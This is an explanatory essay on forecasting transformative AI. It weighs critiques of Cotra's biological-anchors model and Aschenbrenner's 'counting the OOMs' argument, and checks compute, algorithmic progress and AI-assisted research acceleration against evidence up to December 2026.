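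The evidence on the anchors themselves is harder to interpret. Alexander considers the short-horizon anchor ruled out, because AI systems can already do tasks that take people hours and they still aren't AGI. But Cotra's horizon is the time a model needs for one piece of feedback in training, and a model that learns from quick feedback can still complete long tasks. She listed this possibility as one reason the effective horizon might be short.

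### Objections and replies

The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the forecast was mostly a restatement of Moore's Law, the long-running trend towards cheaper computation. If computation keeps getting cheaper for long enough, even the amount needed to rerun evolution eventually becomes affordable. Alexander replied that every forecast has background assumptions, and that it is still useful to work out the date they imply. He conceded that a complicated model can depend on one or two weakly supported numbers. Algorithmic progress, which Nostalgebraist had mentioned only as a secondary example, turned out to be the forecast's largest error.

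Alexander had missed this in his own test in 2022. He changed the weights, lowered the spending limit to 0.1% of GDP, and assumed slower economic growth, faster algorithmic progress and a slower fall in hardware prices, all at once. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, which made the model look robust, but the faster algorithms had largely offset the slower hardware. Changing one input at a time would have been more informative.

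Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, objected that Cotra had used fixed values for the rates of algorithmic progress and price decline. She used these rates to turn her estimate of the computation required, a distribution many orders of magnitude wide, into a date. At 0.4 OOM a year, the 12-OOM gap closes in 30 years. If the rate is 1.5 times higher or lower, the gap takes 20 or 45 years to close, a much bigger change than the five years added or removed by changing the target by a factor of 100. Cotra had published aggressive and conservative versions with medians of 2040 and 2090, and she told Filan that her personal uncertainty was wider than the model's. Neither step put the uncertainty about growth into the main forecast, which gave only about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030.

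Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, rejected the whole method in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. Moravec had predicted the growth of computing power almost exactly, and human-level AI still didn't arrive in 2010. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but Yudkowsky argued that nobody would forecast AI by asking when engineers could supply a computer with that much power, because computers and brains use energy differently. He saw no better reason to expect them to use computation similarly.

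Cotra responds to the Moravec example by saying that Moravec ignored the computation needed for training. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, argued in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the critique addressed assumptions about how transformative AI would be developed that Cotra had explicitly not made.

Yudkowsky also expected researchers to discover new methods long before they could afford the training runs in Cotra's model. He doubted that a steady rate of algorithmic progress could represent such discoveries. If algorithms had improved 50-fold since 2006, he argued, researchers should be able to match the AI of 2021 using 2006 methods and 50 times the compute, which he thought was clearly impossible.

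Alexander quotes evidence from chess offered by the researcher Paul Christiano. Modern software could have won the 1995 computer chess championship with about 50 times less computation than the winner used, but the software of 1995 couldn't reach the standard of 2015 even with vastly more computation. Better algorithms therefore seem necessary for reaching new results, even though they save only a modest amount of computation on old ones. This supports Yudkowsky's doubt about using a single rate, a weakness the ImageNet study shares.

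The argument doesn't by itself favour earlier dates, because a new method could also have needed more compute or taken decades to find. Yudkowsky thought it favoured earlier dates on balance, because he expected AI training to become less like evolution and more like a child's learning. As of 2026, Alexander saw no breakthrough large enough to count as the new paradigm Yudkowsky had in mind, but Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's dates were too late.

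In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard but still valued the method, mainly for setting limits on the date. It works better as a limit on how late AI might arrive than on how early. Training one enormous model with the methods of 2020 is a brute-force approach, so any cleverer approach would bring the date forward, and progress since 2020 has been faster than Cotra expected. The forecast was also good enough for Open Philanthropy's original question, since Cotra's best guess gave an 18% chance of transformative AI by 2036, well above the 10% Karnofsky had suggested in 2016.

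## Aschenbrenner's "counting the OOMs": forecasting AI from growth in compute

Cotra had to estimate how much computation a transformative model would need. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an AI investment fund, used a simpler method that skipped this estimate. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he measured in orders of magnitude (OOMs) how far AI had advanced between OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-4 (2023), and asked how soon it would advance that far again.

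Aschenbrenner expected another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 by the end of 2027. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler, and thought a second such jump could well produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant AI that can fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer.

### Where the five OOMs come from

Aschenbrenner took his figures for training compute from Epoch AI:

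| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Increase over the previous model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 4 × 10^21 | – |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10^23 | 75 times (1.9 OOMs) |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 8 × 10^24 to 4 × 10^25 | 27 to 133 times (1.4 to 2.1 OOMs) |

From GPT-2 to GPT-4, that is an increase of 2,000 to 10,000 times. Aschenbrenner gives the lower end as 3,000, or 3.5 OOMs.

He added 1 to 2 OOMs for algorithmic progress. Between 2012 and 2021, the compute needed for a given result on ImageNet fell by about 0.5 OOM a year, more than twice the rate in the study Cotra had used. Epoch AI found a similar rate for language models, with wider error bars. Four years at that rate would give 2 OOMs. He allowed for as little as 1 because GPT-3 was mostly a bigger GPT-2, and because OpenAI apparently finished the main training of GPT-4 in 2022, less than four years after GPT-2 came out.

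Aschenbrenner expected both trends to continue after GPT-4. Training compute had grown by about 0.5 OOM a year for 15 years. He thought it was very likely to grow by 2 more OOMs by the end of 2027, which would take a cluster of chips costing tens of billions of dollars. He thought 3 OOMs were plausible, with a cluster costing over $100 billion.

| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
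| Training compute | 3.5 to 4 OOMs | 2 to 3 OOMs |
| Algorithmic progress | 1 to 2 OOMs | 1 to 3 OOMs (best guess 2) |
| Effective compute | 4.5 to 6 OOMs | 3 to 6 OOMs (best guess 5) |

Two trends of 0.5 OOM a year add up to 4 OOMs in four years, but Aschenbrenner's best guess is 5, and he doesn't explain the difference. His best guess for algorithms is 2 OOMs, so the other 3 presumably come from compute. That would mean he is assuming the $100 billion cluster he called plausible, not the smaller one he called very likely. Alternatively, the dates may explain the difference, because the end of 2027 is 4.8 years after GPT-4's release in March 2023, and 1 OOM a year over that period gives 4.8 OOMs.

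The fifth OOM matters because 4 OOMs would be a smaller jump than the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Between those two models, training compute grew at a pace that was hard to repeat. It rose by almost 1 OOM a year, about twice the long-run rate, partly because OpenAI went from running a small experiment to filling a whole data centre.

### Unhobbling

Aschenbrenner adds gains from unhobbling to the 5 OOMs. Unhobbling is his word for changes that let a trained model use abilities it already has. Letting a model reason step by step, instead of answering at once, can improve its results on maths problems more than a tenfold increase in effective compute would. Other examples are giving it tools, letting it read longer documents, and having it plan and criticise its own work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested several versions built on the same GPT-4 base model. The base model completed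 5% of METR's tasks, the version OpenAI released completed 20%, and later training and better tools raised this to nearly 40%.

Aschenbrenner left unhobbling out of his total because its value varies so much between tasks. He did estimate the value of the biggest item, getting models to think for longer. In 2024, a model could usefully produce a few hundred tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning, which he equated to a few minutes of human thought. Millions of tokens would be equivalent to months of thought and take 4 OOMs more computation. A 2021 study found that, in the board game Hex, 1.2 OOMs of extra computation during play could replace 1 OOM of training compute. At that rate, 4 OOMs of thinking would be equivalent to 4 ÷ 1.2 = 3.3 OOMs of training. Nobody knew whether a rate measured in Hex would hold for research or programming, and Aschenbrenner raised it only as a possibility.

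### Spreading the uncertainty over OOMs

Aschenbrenner used to think it unreasonable to expect AGI in the 2020s in particular. He explains in an addendum that he changed his mind after deciding that uncertainty about what AGI requires should be spread over OOMs of effective compute rather than over years. Effective compute grows by far more OOMs in some years than in others. At the height of Moore's Law, compute grew by 1 to 1.5 OOMs a decade, while he expected effective compute to grow by more than 10 in the 2020s.

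He didn't expect that pace to last. By 2030, the largest clusters might cost between $100 billion and $1 trillion, about as much as anyone could afford, and spending could then grow only as fast as the economy. Chip designers would have used up the one-time gains from specialising chips for AI. Algorithms would improve more slowly too, because most people who could work on them would already be doing so.

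Suppose AGI needs somewhere between 0 and 12 OOMs more effective compute than current models have, and every OOM in that range is equally likely. Effective compute grows by 1 OOM a year for six years, then by a quarter of an OOM a year.

| Period | OOMs covered | Chance of AGI, spread over OOMs | Chance of AGI, spread over years |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 6 years | 6 | 50% | 20% |
| Next 24 years | 6 | 50% | 80% |

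Each OOM has a 1 in 12 chance, so a fast year gets 8.3% and a slow year 2.1%. Spreading the probability evenly over all 30 years would give each year 3.3%.

The result depends on the width of the range. If the range is 24 OOMs wide, close to the 22 of Cotra's distribution, the first six years get only 25% of the probability. Each of those years is still more likely than any later one, so the argument supports Aschenbrenner's claim that the most likely year for AGI is in this decade. It doesn't show that AGI will probably arrive by the end of the decade, and he accepts that people can reasonably disagree about the median. Cotra also spread her uncertainty over OOMs, but her date was later because she expected progress through them to be much slower.

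### The record up to December 2026

Aschenbrenner's deadline is still a year away, but some of his trends can already be checked. Total investment was roughly on course in mid-2025. He had expected about $150 billion in 2024, doubling every year. In 2025, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft alone planned to spend about $320 billion, though not all of it on AI. The largest clusters were behind his trend, which implied about 300,000 H100-class chips by June 2025. The largest known clusters had 100,000 to 150,000, or 0.3 to 0.5 OOM short. Companies had bought enough chips, so the bottleneck seemed to be powering, cooling and connecting so many in one place.

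Training compute may be further behind. If GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, growth of 0.5 OOM a year gives 6.6 × 10^26 by March 2026. But according to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder and chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. That puts them at least 0.8 OOM below the trend. Even if GPT-4 took only 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, the trend would reach 2.5 × 10^26, still above those models.

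"Most" leaves room for exceptions, and Aschenbrenner's trend is about the largest training runs at any company. In early 2025, xAI's Grok 3 was more than a third of an OOM above the trend line. In a LessWrong discussion of Anthropic's figures, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the company's biggest models could well have used more than 10^26. He guessed that the large model Anthropic plans to start training in January 2027 will take about 1.5 × 10^27. That would be just under the 2 OOMs above GPT-4 that Aschenbrenner considered very likely, and more than an OOM short of 3.

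Effective compute could still be on schedule if algorithms have improved faster than Aschenbrenner expected. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. The higher of the earlier estimates of algorithmic progress, 4-fold and 6.3-fold a year, are 0.6 and 0.8 OOM a year. Over the three years to March 2026, they would put algorithms 0.3 or 0.9 OOM ahead of Aschenbrenner's trend. A lead of 0.9 OOM would cancel a 0.8 OOM shortfall in compute, but a lead of 0.3 OOM wouldn't. Nobody outside the companies can say which estimate is closer, because the companies no longer publish their best methods.

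A model's capabilities also depend less than they used to on its first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. Developers measure how well it predicts by its loss, and a lower loss is better. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, lists the loss of several OpenAI models alongside their scores on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4o and o1 have about the same loss, 0.904, but o1 scores 142.5 and GPT-4o scores 127. GPT-4.5 has a much lower loss, 0.876, but scores 12 points below o3.

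The models that score higher than expected from their loss were trained with a lot of reinforcement learning. In this later stage of training, developers reward a model for solving problems. Aschenbrenner suggested in 2024 that a small amount of it might teach models to plan and to correct their own mistakes. That was one of his better predictions, but he hadn't counted this part of his forecast in OOMs.

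Capabilities haven't followed a single straight line either. The blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in late 2026 on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the best score on Epoch AI's capability index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor in late 2025.

The cause of that second break matters for any extrapolation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and faster growth in training compute didn't explain it. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. nostalgebraist instead suspects that Anthropic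 got the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

If AI is now speeding up its own development, a forecast of 1 OOM a year could soon be far too low. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. But METR's estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 times, which would hardly change the forecast, to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis. The estimate falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

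### From OOMs to an AI researcher

Even with a perfect forecast of effective compute, we wouldn't know what a model could do with it. Aschenbrenner used his judgement to label GPT-2 a "preschooler" and GPT-4 a "high-schooler", and he calls such comparisons "difficult and flawed". A preschooler can learn to use new tools and get along with other children, but GPT-2 could do neither. GPT-4 did well in school exams but couldn't work alone on a project for a day. Aschenbrenner attributed most such failings to hobbling, so "high-schooler" describes GPT-4 with those limits removed.

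In his defence, test scores had risen quickly and, on some measures, predictably. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the best models went from about 5% in 2021 to 50% in 2022 and over 90% by 2024. OpenAI found a consistent trend in coding performance across 6 OOMs of compute. These results are good evidence that another OOM will raise scores, but they don't show which score, if any, corresponds to doing a researcher's job.

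The straight line also doesn't show that, at a fixed price of computation, each OOM of training compute costs ten times as much as the one before. The philosopher Toby Ord raised this objection in "The Scaling Paradox". Aschenbrenner estimates tens of billions of dollars for the second OOM after GPT-4 and more than $100 billion for the third. A fourth would bring the cost to around $1 trillion, which he thinks is about the most anyone could afford. One reply is that better algorithms can supply some OOMs without ten times the hardware, as seems to have happened with the recent Claude models.

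Compute and algorithms aren't fully separate, though, because many new methods help more in larger training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of a method that is 1.1 times as efficient as the old one at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. The method adds 0.04 OOM in the small run and 0.6 in the large one. If compute stops growing, some of the expected algorithmic progress won't happen. Davidson thinks the effect is small if companies measure their progress every few months, because compute changes little in that time.

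Aschenbrenner saw a "very real chance" that progress would stall for lack of data. Meta had trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, and Common Crawl, a huge copy of the web, contains about 30 trillion after simple removal of duplicates. A common rule is that training data should grow by half as many OOMs as compute, so three more OOMs of compute would call for 1.5 more OOMs of data, or about 470 trillion tokens. Reaching that total would mean training on all 30 trillion tokens about 16 times, and he says further repetition stops helping at roughly that point.

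He expected developers to get round this by having models generate their own data and learn from trial and error, as DeepMind's AlphaGo had done by playing Go against itself. The scores of o1 and o3 suggest that this has partly worked. But reinforcement learning is easiest where a developer can check the result, as in Go, maths and much of programming, and the gains may not carry over to open-ended work such as choosing a research question to spend a year on. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan raised this objection in November 2026. It also applies to METR's findings, since much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers.

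AI companies' accounts differ on how much AI speeds up their own research. In its safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), published in October, Google DeepMind found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. AI was automating parts of the work, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. A month later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His claim is hard to reconcile with the October report, unless he meant help with parts of the work or the situation had changed quickly.

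Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. It also says that AI can't yet design and develop its own successor without people. A large increase in the code researchers produce with AI doesn't meet Aschenbrenner's definition of AGI, which requires AI to do a researcher's job fully.
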